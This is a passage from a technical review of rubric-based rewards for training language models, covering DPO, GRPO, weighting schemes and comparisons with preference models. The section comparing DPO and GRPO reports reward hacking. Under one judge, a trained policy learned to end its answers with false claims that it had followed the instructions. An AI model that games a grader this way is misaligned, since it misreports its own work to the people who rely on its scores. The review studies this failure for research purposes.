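The balanced weight did not match the hard gate on a second task, writing programs that process heart recordings on small devices. In a preregistered test, Cieślak and Łubiński balanced the two contrasts for models from three families and predicted that the results would be within 0.04 of the gate's. The success rate was 0.336 lower for Llama, 0.192 lower for Phi and 0.119 higher for Gemma, although every Gemma version performed poorly. The weight tuned for selection matched the gate to within 0.007 this time, because it chose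 between 80% and 99.5% of the same pairs.

Neither way of tuning the weights was therefore reliable, whereas the hard gate ranked at or near the top in most comparisons. The researchers advise using the gate's pairs where possible instead of searching for a weight that produces similar ones. For a rubric, that means applying the essential criteria as a condition instead of relying on large weights to enforce them. rDPO's performance dropped most when Yu and colleagues removed the essentials rules, which also suggests this in a very different task.

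Before training, a developer can also count how often, and in which direction, the selected pairs differ on each criterion. Chen and colleagues did this for HelpSteer3, a public set of human preferences, using a judge to score eight qualities. The two answers differed in completeness in 47.4% of pairs but in the validity of their reasoning in only 14.6%, compared with about 41% for reasoning in Tulu 3. Rubric scoring already produces the verdicts needed for this count. In the two pairs that rDPO's rules take from the bicarbonate answers, each essential criterion favours the chosen answer once and never favours the rejected one. The base deficit criterion favours the rejected answer both times, which is a reason to sample more answers and look for one that includes the base deficit and still beats B and C.

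## Using the rubric score as a reward in reinforcement learning

Unlike DPO, GRPO uses the score of every sampled answer, and the policy keeps writing new answers as it changes.

### One step with four answers

Suppose the policy writes the four bicarbonate answers and the judge scores them with the signed formula. A gets 21/23, B gets 13/23, and C and D get 15/23 each. The mean is 16/23 and the standard deviation is 3/23. A's advantage is therefore (21 − 16)/3, or +1.67. B's is −1, and C and D each get −0.33.

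As *Focal Reward* (2026) explains, GRPO assigns an answer's advantage to every token in it (a token is a word or part of one). For each token $t$ of answer $i$, training then increases

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

where $A_i$ is the advantage and $\rho_t$ is the token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability when the policy wrote the answer. The limit $\epsilon$ is often 0.2. The update makes the tokens of A likelier, but the incentive stops once a token's probability has risen by 20%. It makes the tokens of B less likely, and stops once they have fallen by 20%.

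D gives the safe dose, the formula and the reason, yet its advantage is negative. *CompoWorld* (2026), which trains general-purpose agents, writes the advantage as a sum over criteria, which shows why:

$$A_i = \frac{1}{W\sigma}\sum_k w_k\,(c_{ik} - p_k)$$

Here $W$ is the total weight, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores, $c_{ik}$ is 1 if answer $i$ meets criterion $k$, and $p_k$ is the share of the group that meets it. Avoiding a pitfall counts as meeting a criterion. Three of the four answers state the formula, so D gains only 5 × 0.25 = 1.25 points over the group average by stating it. D gains another 1.25 for the safe dose. But three answers also use the patient's data, and D loses 3 × 0.75 = 2.25 points by omitting them.

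### What partial credit adds and what it blurs

The same four answers produce very different updates under stricter rewards:

| Reward | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric score with partial credit | +1.67 | −1 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| 1 if every criterion is met, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 if both essential criteria are met, otherwise 0 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Rubric score, cut to 0 if an essential criterion fails | +1.30 | −0.97 | −0.97 | +0.65 |

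Under the all-or-nothing reward, every answer fails, even A, which doesn't mention the base deficit, so the policy learns nothing. The essentials-only reward separates the acceptable answers from the unacceptable ones, but it gives the nearly complete A the same score as the minimal D.

The sum of the advantages of the answers that meet a criterion roughly measures how strongly the group pushes the policy towards meeting it.

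| Criterion | Weight | Answers that meet it | Push with partial credit | Push with essentials only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula (essential) | 5 | A, B, D | +0.33 | +1 |
| Safe dose (essential) | 5 | A, C, D | +1 | +1 |
| Reason for partial correction | 4 | A, C, D | +1 | +1 |
| Calculation steps | 3 | A, B | +0.67 | 0 |
| Patient data | 3 | A, B, C | +0.33 | −1 |
| Base deficit | 2 | B, C | −1.33 | −2 |
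| Overcorrection (pitfall avoided) | 1 | A, C, D | +1 | +1 |

Partial credit encourages the policy to show its calculation and use the patient's data, which the essentials-only reward leaves unrewarded or discourages. But it encourages stating the formula only a third as strongly as giving the safe dose, even though the two have the same weight, because B also states the formula and scores badly for other reasons. Both rewards discourage mentioning the base deficit, although the rubric gives 2 points for it, because only B and C happen to mention it. Preference pairs have the same problem, but GRPO usually samples more than four answers and draws new ones throughout training, so many of these coincidences cancel out.

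Partial credit can also reward an unacceptable answer when the rest of the group is worse. If the policy had written only B, C and D, C would get an advantage of +0.71 despite failing an essential criterion. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) reports this problem in agents that search the web. When few answers in a group were correct, as was common early in training, rubric credit gave some incorrect ones a positive advantage. The researchers therefore added rubric credit only to answers whose final result was correct. The last row of the first table applies a similar rule to the bicarbonate answers.

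Experiments have given mixed results on whether partial credit is worth these drawbacks. For *AdvancedIF* (2025), researchers at Meta used model-written rubrics to train a model to follow complicated instructions, and compared three rewards. The model scored 58.1 with the all-or-nothing reward, 53.6 with the fraction of criteria met, and 55.7 with an equal mix of the two. The researchers suspect the all-or-nothing reward worked best because the benchmark also counts only complete successes, and because the judge's errors on single criteria add noise to the fraction.

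Judge errors can't be the whole explanation, because partial credit can also hold training back. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy on prompts with two constraints each, such as starting the answer with a verb, drawn from a public benchmark. Giving 0.5 for each constraint satisfied could lead to less progress than giving 1 for satisfying both and 0 otherwise. Once a policy gets half the reward from the easier constraint, training may push it less toward satisfying the harder one.

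Whether an all-or-nothing reward works well probably depends on how often the policy meets every criterion. If it meets each of seven criteria 80% of the time, independently, then about 21% of its answers meet all seven, and nearly every group of 16 contains a complete success, so the all-or-nothing reward works well. But the expert-written rubrics in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) have a median of 19 criteria, and the policy initially met 57.9% of the criteria. If the criteria were independent, only about one answer in 32,000 would meet all 19. Real criteria are correlated, so the true figure would be higher, but most groups would still contain no complete success, and the policy would learn nothing from them. A developer with long rubrics therefore needs partial credit at least at the start, and could switch to a stricter reward once complete successes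 become common.

### Rubrics as Rewards

Most later work builds on an experiment by Gunjal and colleagues, who trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 20,000 medical prompts and, separately, on about 20,000 science prompts. GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini wrote the science rubrics, both from reference answers, with an average of 7.5 criteria per prompt. The policy generated 16 answers to each prompt, GPT-4o-mini judged them, and training ran for 300 steps on eight GPUs.

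They compared several rewards with the same starting policy:

- **Direct mark:** the judge reads the prompt and the answer and gives a mark from 1 to 10.
- **Mark against a reference:** the judge also sees a reference answer.
- **Generic rubric:** every prompt has the same four equally weighted criteria, which ask whether the answer is correct, complete, concise and helpful.
- **Specific rubric:** each prompt has its own criteria, scored with either a weighted sum or an overall mark.

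Training with the specific rubric and an overall mark worked best. Models trained this way scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench than those trained with direct marks, and up to 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions. These gains are relative, so a 7% gain would raise a score of 30 to about 32. The advantage over training with marks against a reference was small but consistent.

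The GPQA gain matters more than its size suggests. GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward in training and also graded HealthBench, so some of the 31% gain there may come from answers that suit that judge. GPQA answers are either right or wrong, so the gain on GPQA is much less likely to have this cause.

The generic rubric did worse than the specific ones. With the generic rubric, the judge would check the answer to the bicarbonate question for factual errors, but would have to identify 780 mEq in four hours as dangerous without help. The specific rubric includes the correct dose. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the information in the criteria rather than from having a checklist.

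Their smaller experiment on HealthBench conversations supports this. Training on the judge's direct marks led to a score of 23.9%, training on marks against a reference answer led to 31.7%, and training with model-written rubrics based on reference answers led to 35.9%. Showing the judge the reference answer produced about two-thirds of the total gain, and breaking that answer into criteria produced the rest.

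Rubrics also helped weaker judges, though unevenly. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the trained policy scored 26.7% with rubrics and 22.0% without. With a 14-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the scores were 25.0% and 24.9%.

### Do hand-set weights matter?

Gunjal and colleagues' test of importance labels, on rubrics by o3-mini, also included a run without pitfall criteria:

| Rubrics used in training | HealthBench score |
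|---|---|
| All criteria, with importance labels | 37.2% |
| All criteria, without importance labels | 38.8% |
| No pitfall criteria | 37.2% |
| Essential criteria only | 34.9% |

Neither the labels nor the pitfalls made a clear difference to the average score, given how much near-identical runs in the paper differ. The loss from keeping only the essential criteria is somewhat larger. This makes sense because a reward that gives A and D the same score doesn't train the policy to write answers like A rather than D, and HealthBench gives credit for the extra content in A.

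Weights can still matter a great deal for particular answers. With equal weights, A meets six of the seven bicarbonate criteria, C meets five, and B and D meet four. The advantages become +1.51 for A, +0.30 for C, and −0.90 for B and D. Training would therefore discourage B and D equally, even though one is a short, safe answer and the other recommends a dangerous dose.

*RUBAS* (2026) trained agents to act safely and compared weights that the judge generated for each task with one fixed set for all tasks. The fixed weights scored 0.1 to 3.0 points higher on safety across three models, and usefulness differed by at most a point. But a person had chosen sensible fixed weights, so the comparison tests whether weights need to vary between tasks, not whether weights matter.

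In *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026), a language model compared every pair of criteria in a rubric and decided which was more important. A procedure then corrected inconsistent comparisons and turned the results into weights. Reinforcement learning with these weights improved a 3-billion-parameter policy's win rate on AlpacaEval, a general chat benchmark, by 40.87% over the untrained model, compared with 14.12% for equal weights. This is the strongest evidence so far that good weights can help in training, though it is limited to general chat and a small policy.

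The paper warns that a model may not know enough to weigh medical criteria and suggests using experts' comparisons for them. This could suit experts, since choosing the more important of two criteria is easier than deciding whether one deserves a weight of 6 or 7. The seven bicarbonate criteria form 21 pairs, which a doctor could compare in a few minutes. A rubric of 18 criteria, the PRBench average, has 153 pairs, so the developer would have to choose a subset to ask about.

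Yazdani and colleagues point out that even a well-chosen weight reflects how much a criterion should count, not how well it separates the current answers. Some methods therefore adjust the weights during training. POW3R, which they cite, scales human weights by how much the verdicts differ within the group. *CompoWorld* gives more weight to criteria that the policy often fails. With this adjustment, its evaluation score started lower (about 0.63, against 0.68 without it) but was higher after 110 steps (about 0.75, against 0.70).

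Such adjustments can undo the experts' priorities. Suppose each bicarbonate weight is multiplied by the share of the four answers that fail the criterion. The safe dose drops from 5 points to 1.25, because three answers already give it, and the calculation steps drop from 3 to 1.5. A then scores 6 points, B 4.5, C 4.25 and D 3.75, so B now ranks second despite its dangerous dose. A developer adapting weights should probably adjust only those of the non-essential criteria.

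Criteria with negative weights can also make training less effective. Li, Zhao and colleagues, whose RubricHub project is described below, trained a medical policy with and without these pitfall criteria. It scored 63.2 on HealthBench with them and 66.2 without them. They attribute the drop to the judge, which is less accurate on negative criteria. But omitting the pitfall criteria leaves some dangerous errors unpenalized, so it may be better to test the judge on these criteria and reword the ones it gets wrong.

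### A judge with the answer key

Gunjal's rubrics contained facts from a reference answer. In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, an ICML 2026 paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues gave the judge the source itself. They used roughly 100,000 scientific and technical documents to create about as many questions, each with a passage and a rubric of 5 to 10 weighted criteria. A large open model, GPT-OSS-120B, wrote the questions and rubrics. During training, the policy received only the question, while a smaller judge, GPT-OSS-20B, received the question, the passage and the rubric.

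This division also saves money, because the developer uses the expensive model only once, to write the rubrics, and the cheaper one to judge every answer. Each training step produced 2,048 answers to judge, 32 for each of 64 prompts.

Their version of the advantage compares each answer with the average of the others, leaving out the answer itself:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

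In a group of four, this multiplies every advantage by 4/3, so A would get +2.22 instead of +1.67. In a group of 32, the change is only 3%. The order of the answers stays the same.

The policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, scored 26.1% on held-out questions before training. Training it to imitate answers from the same documents raised the score to 41.8%, while GRPO, starting from the same original model, raised it to 71.7%. The same judge graded the training and test answers, so some of GRPO's gain could come from gaming the judge. Bhattarai and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't ruled this out.

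Tests without a rubric judge showed smaller improvements:

| Benchmark | Before training | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 84.53 | 85.44 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 50.06 | 52.88 |
| GPQA Main (science, multiple choice) | 25.22 | 33.93 |
| GPQA-Diamond (its hardest questions) | 24.24 | 32.32 |

The untrained policy did no better on GPQA than guessing among the four options, so part of the improvement may come from learning to answer in a usable form instead of learning to reason about science. The gain on GPQA-Diamond amounts to 16 more correct answers out of 198 questions in a single training run, although it looks like the most impressive result.

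The paper also gives a mathematical argument for using many criteria. If the judge makes independent errors of equal variance $\tau^2$ on each criterion, the variance of the error in the total score is

$$\frac{\tau^2}{M_{\text{eff}}}, \qquad M_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_k w_k\right)^2}{\sum_k w_k^2}$$

For the bicarbonate rubric, $M_{\text{eff}}$ is 23²/89, or 5.9, so its seven unequally weighted criteria reduce noise about as well as six equally weighted ones would. If the judge gets one verdict in ten wrong at random, the error in the score has a standard deviation of about 0.12, nearly as large as the 0.13 standard deviation of the four answers' scores. A single group can easily push the policy in the wrong direction, so training relies on thousands of groups to average out the errors.

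That only works if the errors are independent, which is doubtful here because the judge graded a whole rubric in one call. GRPO also magnifies noise when the answers are almost equally good, because it divides by a very small standard deviation.

### RubricHub and harder criteria

A rubric stops being useful when most answers meet all of its criteria. In *RubricHub*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this for about 110,000 prompts in medicine, science, writing, instruction following and chat. Models wrote all the rubrics in three stages. First, several models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, each drafted criteria from the prompt and a reference answer, following a list of rules for good rubrics. Next, a model merged the drafts. Finally, a model compared two of the best answers and added criteria for whatever made them exceptional. Medical and writing prompts had more than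 30 criteria on average. Even Qwen3-235B, a strong model, scored only about 0.6.

The researchers first had GPT-5.1 write six answers to each of a sample of prompts, kept the one with the highest rubric score if it scored above 0.6, and trained the policy to imitate the resulting 30,000 answers. They then trained the policy using DAPO, a variant of GRPO, with the normalised weighted sum as the reward and eight answers per prompt. Code checked measurable criteria such as word counts, and GPT-OSS-120B judged the rest.

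| Training of Qwen3-14B-Base | HealthBench | Arena-Hard V2 (chat) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.8 | 5.2 |
| Imitation of high-scoring answers | 44.4 | 34.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 66.2 | 65.6 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 69.3 | 74.4 |

The gains are exaggerated because training started from a raw text predictor. A fairer starting point is the official chat version of the same model, which scores 46.7 on HealthBench without extended reasoning. The trained model scored 69.3, above the 67.2 of GPT-5, a far larger model, but HealthBench and a sum over 30 criteria both reward broad coverage. In KMed-31B, most of the HealthBench gain from a weighted sum disappeared after a correction for length. Li and colleagues penalised only very long answers and did not report length-corrected scores.

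The comparison of rubrics is more informative because it held the questions constant. The 14-billion-parameter policy scored 47.7 on HealthBench when trained with Gunjal's original medical rubrics and 62.1 when trained with new ones. On ResearchQA, a benchmark of scholarly questions, the corresponding scores were 76.7 and 82.5.

The three-stage procedure added 5.3 points on the full medical set over rubrics that GPT-5.1 wrote in a single pass, which led to a score of 60.9. The drafting rules raised this to 63.8, merging several models' drafts to 65.0, and the harder criteria to 66.2. A developer could therefore get most of the benefit by having a current model write the rubrics, and could spend the remaining effort on checking them.

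The choice of judge had an effect of similar size. Replacing GPT-OSS-120B with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model lowered the HealthBench score from 66.2 to 60.3. Using Qwen3-235B gave a score of 66.4, about the same as with GPT-OSS-120B, but took several times as long.

### Experts' rubrics and tool use

Unlike in the last two projects, the policy that Mehta and colleagues trained at the data company Surge AI learned from expert-written criteria. Domain experts wrote 1,000 prompts, mostly for business writing, scheduling and similar office work, with 10 to 40 criteria each, and a second expert reviewed them. The experts also tested whether the judge applied each criterion correctly. They graded a reference answer by hand and checked that the judge agreed, then edited the answer to change the correct verdict and checked that the judge's verdict changed too. One criterion asked for a poem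 without alliteration, and the judge counted the phrase "his heart" as alliteration. The expert fixed the criterion by defining poetic alliteration.

The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy on about 900 of the prompts, with GPT-5-mini as judge. On the held-out prompts, the share of criteria the policy met rose from 57.9% to 73.4%, close to the 73.9% scored by a Qwen3 model about 60 times larger without this training. The policy also improved on tests written by other teams, from 28.2% to 36.6% on AdvancedIF and from 41.1% to 51.2% on MultiChallenge. The MultiChallenge gain is encouraging because that benchmark tests longer conversations, while the training prompts were all single requests.

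These results come from one run. They show that a small set of expert rubrics can work well, but they don't show that expert rubrics work better than model-written ones, because Mehta and colleagues did not train a policy on model-written rubrics for the same prompts. The experiment also did not test the effect of weights, since every criterion counted equally.

A rubric can also grade the steps an agent takes. *Improving Multi-Turn Tool Use with GRPO* (Dumitru, Rane and colleagues, 2026) reports that Scale trained Qwen2.5-14B on 3,000 of its own tasks. The agent had to use databases, calendars, email and other software, often in a dozen or more steps. To save memory, the researchers used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged each item in a task's rubric as passed or failed, and the reward was the share of essential items passed, ignoring optional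 ones.

On MCP Atlas, a benchmark for this kind of work, the trained agent covered 30.4% of rubric items, up from 23.5%. It scored at least 0.5 on 31.9% of tasks, up from 15.8%, and at least 0.75 on 17.3%, up from 7.7%. It also made fewer failed calls and more often stopped on its own instead of reaching the limit.

Partial credit was central to the design. An agent that completes three of five essential steps gets 0.6, whereas it would get nothing if only complete success were rewarded. Dumitru and colleagues argue that an all-or-nothing reward would have left most groups of attempts without a signal, because more than 85% of attempts didn't fully solve the task. This is plausible, but they report no run with such a reward. They also had to shorten outputs and limit the number of steps, because one long database reply could fill half of the agent's available memory.

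In the published example, an agent was asked to compare two months of billing complaints. It correctly traced who wrote the first comment on a support ticket and when that person last logged in. It then looked for customer satisfaction figures in a stock-price tool and wrongly reported that complaints had fallen by 100%. If the rest of the group did worse, partial credit for the correct steps also reinforces the stock-price search, because every token in the response gets the same advantage.

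Mehta and colleagues describe a similar project in CoreCraft, a simulated company with expert-written rubrics. They trained a much larger model, GLM 4.6, for one pass through the training tasks, with 16 attempts at each. The share of held-out tasks it fully solved rose from 25.4% to 36.8%. It also improved by 4.5 to 7.4 points on three tool-use benchmarks it hadn't trained on. The larger gains on complete solutions suggest that a capable agent can still learn to finish tasks when it is rewarded for partial progress.

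### DPO or GRPO?

Liu and Wang trained policies with both DPO and GRPO, starting each time from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and using the same set of about 21,600 prompts. Models wrote all the rubrics. The DPO pairs came from the best-and-worst selection described earlier. For GRPO, the policy wrote six answers per prompt and ReVeR scored each one. They tested two versions of ReVeR. The rubric writer in the first was trained only to imitate a larger model, while the one in the second was also trained by reinforcement learning to predict human preferences. They compared these with two older systems, Rubric-RM and Rubric-ARM, whose judges read two answers at a time and compare them.

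| Source of the reward | Average after DPO | Average after GRPO | Answers claiming compliance after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 53.9 | 53.9 | 1 of 541 |
| ReVeR, first version | 57.9 | 56.6 | 2 of 541 |
| ReVeR, second version | 57.4 | 57.4 | 2 of 541 |
| Rubric-RM | 55.1 | 55.1 | 1 of 541 |
| Rubric-ARM | 55.5 | 51.8 | 56 of 541 |

The averages cover Arena-Hard, on which a model judges open-ended answers, and three instruction-following benchmarks. With ReVeR, the two methods did about equally well. Each policy was trained only once, so DPO's 1.3-point lead with the first version means little.

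Rubric-ARM is the exception. It improved the policy slightly when used as a source of pairs for DPO, but when it was used as the reward for GRPO, the policy learned to praise itself. Of the policy's 541 answers on IFEval, 56 ended with an explicit claim to have followed the instructions. The policy's score for strictly following instructions on that benchmark fell from 72.1 to 63.4. On another benchmark, it broke 63% of the rules about capital letters, up from 4% before training. Its Arena-Hard score rose from 52.9 to 62.0, but most of that gain disappeared after a correction for style.

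One of the paper's examples suggests why such claims might work. A prompt required the letter "p" at least 15 times, and one answer contained 16 while the other contained 13. ReVeR's judge counted them with a program and chose correctly in all six trials. Rubric-ARM's judge only read the answers and chose the wrong one every time. A judge that can't count has little evidence except the claims in the answer. The policies trained with ReVeR made at most two such claims under either method.

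GRPO gave the policy more opportunity to exploit this weakness. With DPO, the judge grades a fixed set of answers, most of which contain no such claims, so the pairs can teach the policy to make them only if some of those answers already do. With GRPO, once a few answers with a claim score well, the policy writes more of them, and the judge rewards those too. The comparison is imperfect because Rubric-ARM used a series of direct comparisons to choose pairs for DPO but constructed the reward for GRPO differently. Liu and Wang also don't report the number of claims for Rubric-ARM's DPO policy.

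DPO can require more grading than GRPO. In this experiment, the judge scored each of the eight DPO answers twice, or 16 gradings per prompt, while GRPO needed six for its single pass through the data. But the developer can reuse the DPO gradings to try several rules for choosing pairs, whereas every change to the rubric or the formula in GRPO requires a new run with new gradings.

DPO is the safer choice for a first attempt with experts' rubrics, because the experts can read a sample of the pairs before training and check whether the judge ranks the right answers higher for the right reasons. GRPO becomes more attractive once the judge passes this check, particularly for long tasks on which the policy rarely succeeds at first, because the policy can learn from improvements that no fixed set of answers contains.

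## Rubric rewards compared with learned preference models

Anyone can download a public preference model and use it to score any answer to any prompt. An expert needs hours to write a rubric that covers one prompt, so the work is justified only if rubrics have some advantage over preference models.

| | Preference model | Rubric with a judge |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard | The people or models that compared answers, without stating it | The author of the criteria and weights, in writing |
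| Data needed | Thousands to millions of compared answers | One rubric per training prompt |
| Explaining a score | Guesswork from scored examples | The verdict on each criterion |
| Correcting a mistake | New comparisons and retraining | A new criterion, weight or judge, then regrading |
| Cost of scoring an answer | One pass through one model | One or more judge calls, sometimes one per criterion |

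None of this shows which reward trains the better policy or remains effective longer under heavy training. Gunjal and colleagues compared rubrics mostly with direct scores from an untrained judge. Fewer experiments include trained preference models, and in nearly all of those, language models wrote the rubric criteria.

### One training recipe, five labellers

The cleanest comparison is in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*. Its method, reinforcement learning from checklist feedback (RLCF), trains with DPO despite its name. The researchers kept the prompts, the starting policy and nearly all of the DPO recipe fixed, and varied how they chose the better of two answers.

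The prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. For each of 130,000 instructions, four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters wrote answers of varying quality. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct read these answers, listed the ways an answer could fail, and turned the list into a checklist of yes-or-no questions with weights from 0 to 100. The researchers added one question to every checklist, with a weight of 100, on whether the answer addresses the request directly and in a suitable tone. In early trials without this question, the policy sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself.

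The policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then wrote two answers to each prompt. For every question on the checklist, the 72-billion-parameter judge marked each answer from 0 to 100 25 separate times, and the researchers averaged the marks. If a program could test a requirement exactly, such as a mandatory keyword, a model wrote the program, and the researchers averaged the program's result (0 or 100) with the judge's average mark. For example, if the judge's marks for a keyword question average 80 but the program finds no keyword, the answer gets 40 on that question. If that question has a weight of 100, and the answer gets 90 on another with a weight of 50, its total score is the weighted average, (100 × 40 + 50 × 90)/150, or about 57.

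The researchers kept the 40% of pairs with the largest gap on any one question, and labelled the answer with the higher total as chosen. They compared this method with four other labellers:

- **Skywork**, a preference model with 27 billion parameters, which ranked fourth on the RewardBench leaderboard at the time.
- **ArmoRM**, a preference model with 8 billion parameters.
- **UltraFeedback-style marks**, for which the 72-billion-parameter judge scored instruction following, helpfulness, truthfulness and honesty from 1 to 5.
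- **A plain judge**, the same model again, which gave 25 overall marks from 0 to 100 without a checklist.

| Labeller | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (policy before DPO) | 75.0 | 78.1 | 82.6 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Skywork | 75.8 | 82.0 | 79.4 | **55.1** | **44.8** |
| ArmoRM | 73.8 | 83.5 | 81.2 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| UltraFeedback-style marks | 71.5 | 80.0 | 80.8 | 52.8 | 33.7 |
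| Plain judge | 73.0 | 76.1 | 81.5 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| RLCF | **77.3** | **84.1** | **84.4** | 54.6 | 36.2 |

The first three benchmarks test whether answers follow detailed instructions. The last two measure win rates in general chat, as judged by a model. RLCF was the only labeller that raised all five scores. However, the IFEval column uses the benchmark's lenient scoring. Under strict scoring, RLCF barely changed the policy's score (72.6, against 72.5 before), while the other labellers lowered it to between 68.0 and 70.2.

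Skywork won both chat benchmarks, and AlpacaEval by a wide margin. It still led RLCF after a correction for length, by 41.5 to 37.1, so longer answers don't explain the win. ArmoRM and the UltraFeedback-style scores also beat RLCF on that measure. A developer who mainly wanted a better general chatbot would have done better with Skywork. RLCF's checklists did best on prompts with many explicit requirements, as one would expect.

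The comparison with the plain judge is the most informative because the same model gave both sets of marks. Training on its labels without a checklist lowered all five scores, so the checklist made the difference, not the judge's size or knowledge. The preference models' pairs were selected by the gap in total score, but this probably doesn't explain the difference, since the same rule had little effect with RLCF unless 90% of the pairs were discarded.

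The gains depended on giving the model that wrote the checklists sample answers as well as the instruction. When the checklists were written from the instruction alone, the trained policy scored 74.3 on IFEval and 82.5 on FollowBench, no better than before training. Gains were also less reliable when training began from the base model instead of the instruction-tuned one. In that setting, training the model to imitate the WildChat answers worked slightly better on FollowBench than RLCF (68.4 against 67.5).

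Grading took 92 hours on eight H100 processors, while DPO training took about three hours. At 25 scores per question, a five-question checklist needs 125 scores per answer, whereas a preference model needs one pass. Reducing this to five scores per question cut grading time to 40 hours and kept most of the benefit on IFEval and InFoBench, but the gains on FollowBench became less consistent.

### Why the better predictor taught less

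RewardBench measures how often a labeller picks the answer that the benchmark's own labels mark as better. The checklists did worse than both preference models on safety and reasoning:

| Labeller | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | – | 89.9 | 93.0 | 98.1 |
| ArmoRM | 96.9 | 76.8 | 90.5 | 97.3 |
| Checklists | 90.0 | 80.7 | 71.4 | 88.5 |

The method probably causes the low safety score. A checklist drawn from a dangerous request measures whether the answer did what the user wanted, so a proper refusal fails it. Experts can avoid this by writing criteria for when to refuse, but a developer shouldn't expect checklists like these to replace safety training.

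Skywork predicted preferences better than the checklists did, but the policy trained with it followed instructions less well than the one trained with checklists. Earlier studies that the paper cites also found only a weak link between a reward model's accuracy and its usefulness in training.

A benchmark counts every pair equally, while the RLCF recipe discards 60% of its pairs. Training therefore depends on whether the labels are right on the remaining pairs and on how the answers in those pairs differ. A benchmark may also pair a strong model's answer with a weak model's, but in training both answers come from the same policy and may differ by only one missed instruction.

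The kind of error matters too. DPO can largely average out random mistakes on 10% of pairs, but if a labeller is wrong on only 5%, always because it favours the longer answer, the policy will learn to write longer answers. GRPO is also affected by the spacing of the scores, whereas accuracy tests check only their order.

### Errors among the best answers

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, give a mathematical reason why two equally accurate rewards can produce very different policies. They rank all the answers that the untrained policy might write by true quality, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Suppose the reward that training uses also runs from 0 to 1 and differs only in the order it gives the answers. The average quality after training is then

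$$W = \int_0^1 q(u)\, w(u)\, du, \qquad w(u) = \frac{e^{u/\beta}}{\int_0^1 e^{v/\beta}\, dv}$$

Here $u$ is the reward, $q(u)$ is the true quality of an answer with that reward, $w(u)$ is the weight that training gives that answer, and $\beta$ sets how close the policy must stay to the reference model, as in DPO. $W$ is also the probability that an answer from the trained policy beats one from the untrained policy. The weight grows steeply with the reward, so the answers with the highest rewards largely determine the result.

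A reward that exactly reverses the order of the better half of the answers, but is otherwise correct, ranks 75% of random pairs correctly. So does a reward that reverses only the worse half, which means both get the same score on an accuracy test. But with $\beta = 0.1$, $W$ is 0.60 for the first and 0.90 for the second, which is almost the value for a perfect reward. As $\beta$ shrinks and optimisation gets heavier, $W$ falls towards 0.50 for the first, the same as with no training, and approaches 1 for the second.

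The proof assumes that equally good answers always get the same reward. Many real errors break this assumption. For example, a reward that favours length gives different scores to equally good answers. The result explains why errors at the top of the reward range do so much harm, but it doesn't show whether rubrics or preference models make fewer of them.

Rubrics can fail to distinguish between the best answers, because two good answers often meet the same criteria. In a medical example from Zhang and colleagues, two answers correctly diagnose a dangerous clot behind the eye, and both score 18 out of 20. Zhang's team had GPT-4.1 compare such answers and revise the rubric to separate them. One new criterion gave credit for an urgent scan to confirm the diagnosis. On the revised rubric, the answers scored 25 and 22 out of 27. The researchers repeated this step, each time using the two answers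 that scored highest on the current rubric.

The answers for these comparisons came from stronger models, because the policy rarely writes excellent ones. A preference model trained on them may learn the stronger models' style instead of the substance. To test this, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO on 5,000 medical prompts, using either rubrics or a preference model. GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics, labelled the pairs for the preference model, and judged the final win rates.

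| Reward | Win rate against Qwen3-8B | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Preference model, pairs from the policy | 26.8% | 30.4 |
| Preference model, pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.4% | 28.0 |
| Preference model, both sets of pairs | 30.7% | 30.3 |
| Rubrics written from the prompt alone | 21.7% | 30.0 |
| Rubrics revised with one pair from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.5% | 31.6 |
| Rubrics revised with four pairs from 16 strong models | 34.4% | 35.1 |

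Rubrics written from the prompt alone did no better than the simplest preference model, and only the revised rubrics were clearly better. Adding Gemini's answers to the preference model's training data raised the win rate but not the HealthBench score, which fits the suspicion that the preference model had learned to reward style.

The comparison favored the rubrics, though. The best rubrics drew on answers from 16 leading models, while the preference model learned only from answers by the policy itself and one of those models, Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-4.1-mini applied the rubrics, whereas the preference model was a Llama with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on only 5,000 to 10,000 pairs. According to the paper, others have trained good preference models on up to 20 million pairs. HealthBench also grades with rubrics, which may have helped the policy trained on them. The results suggest that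 carefully revised rubrics beat a small preference model when comparisons are scarce, as they often are in specialist fields.

In longer runs, policies trained on the unrevised rubrics, or on rubrics revised only once, peaked early and then declined quickly in both win rate and benchmark score. With the repeatedly revised rubrics, the decline came much later. These runs show that better criteria delay over-optimisation, but they did not compare rubrics with preference models, so they don't show that over-optimisation starts later with rubrics.

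### Stronger preference models

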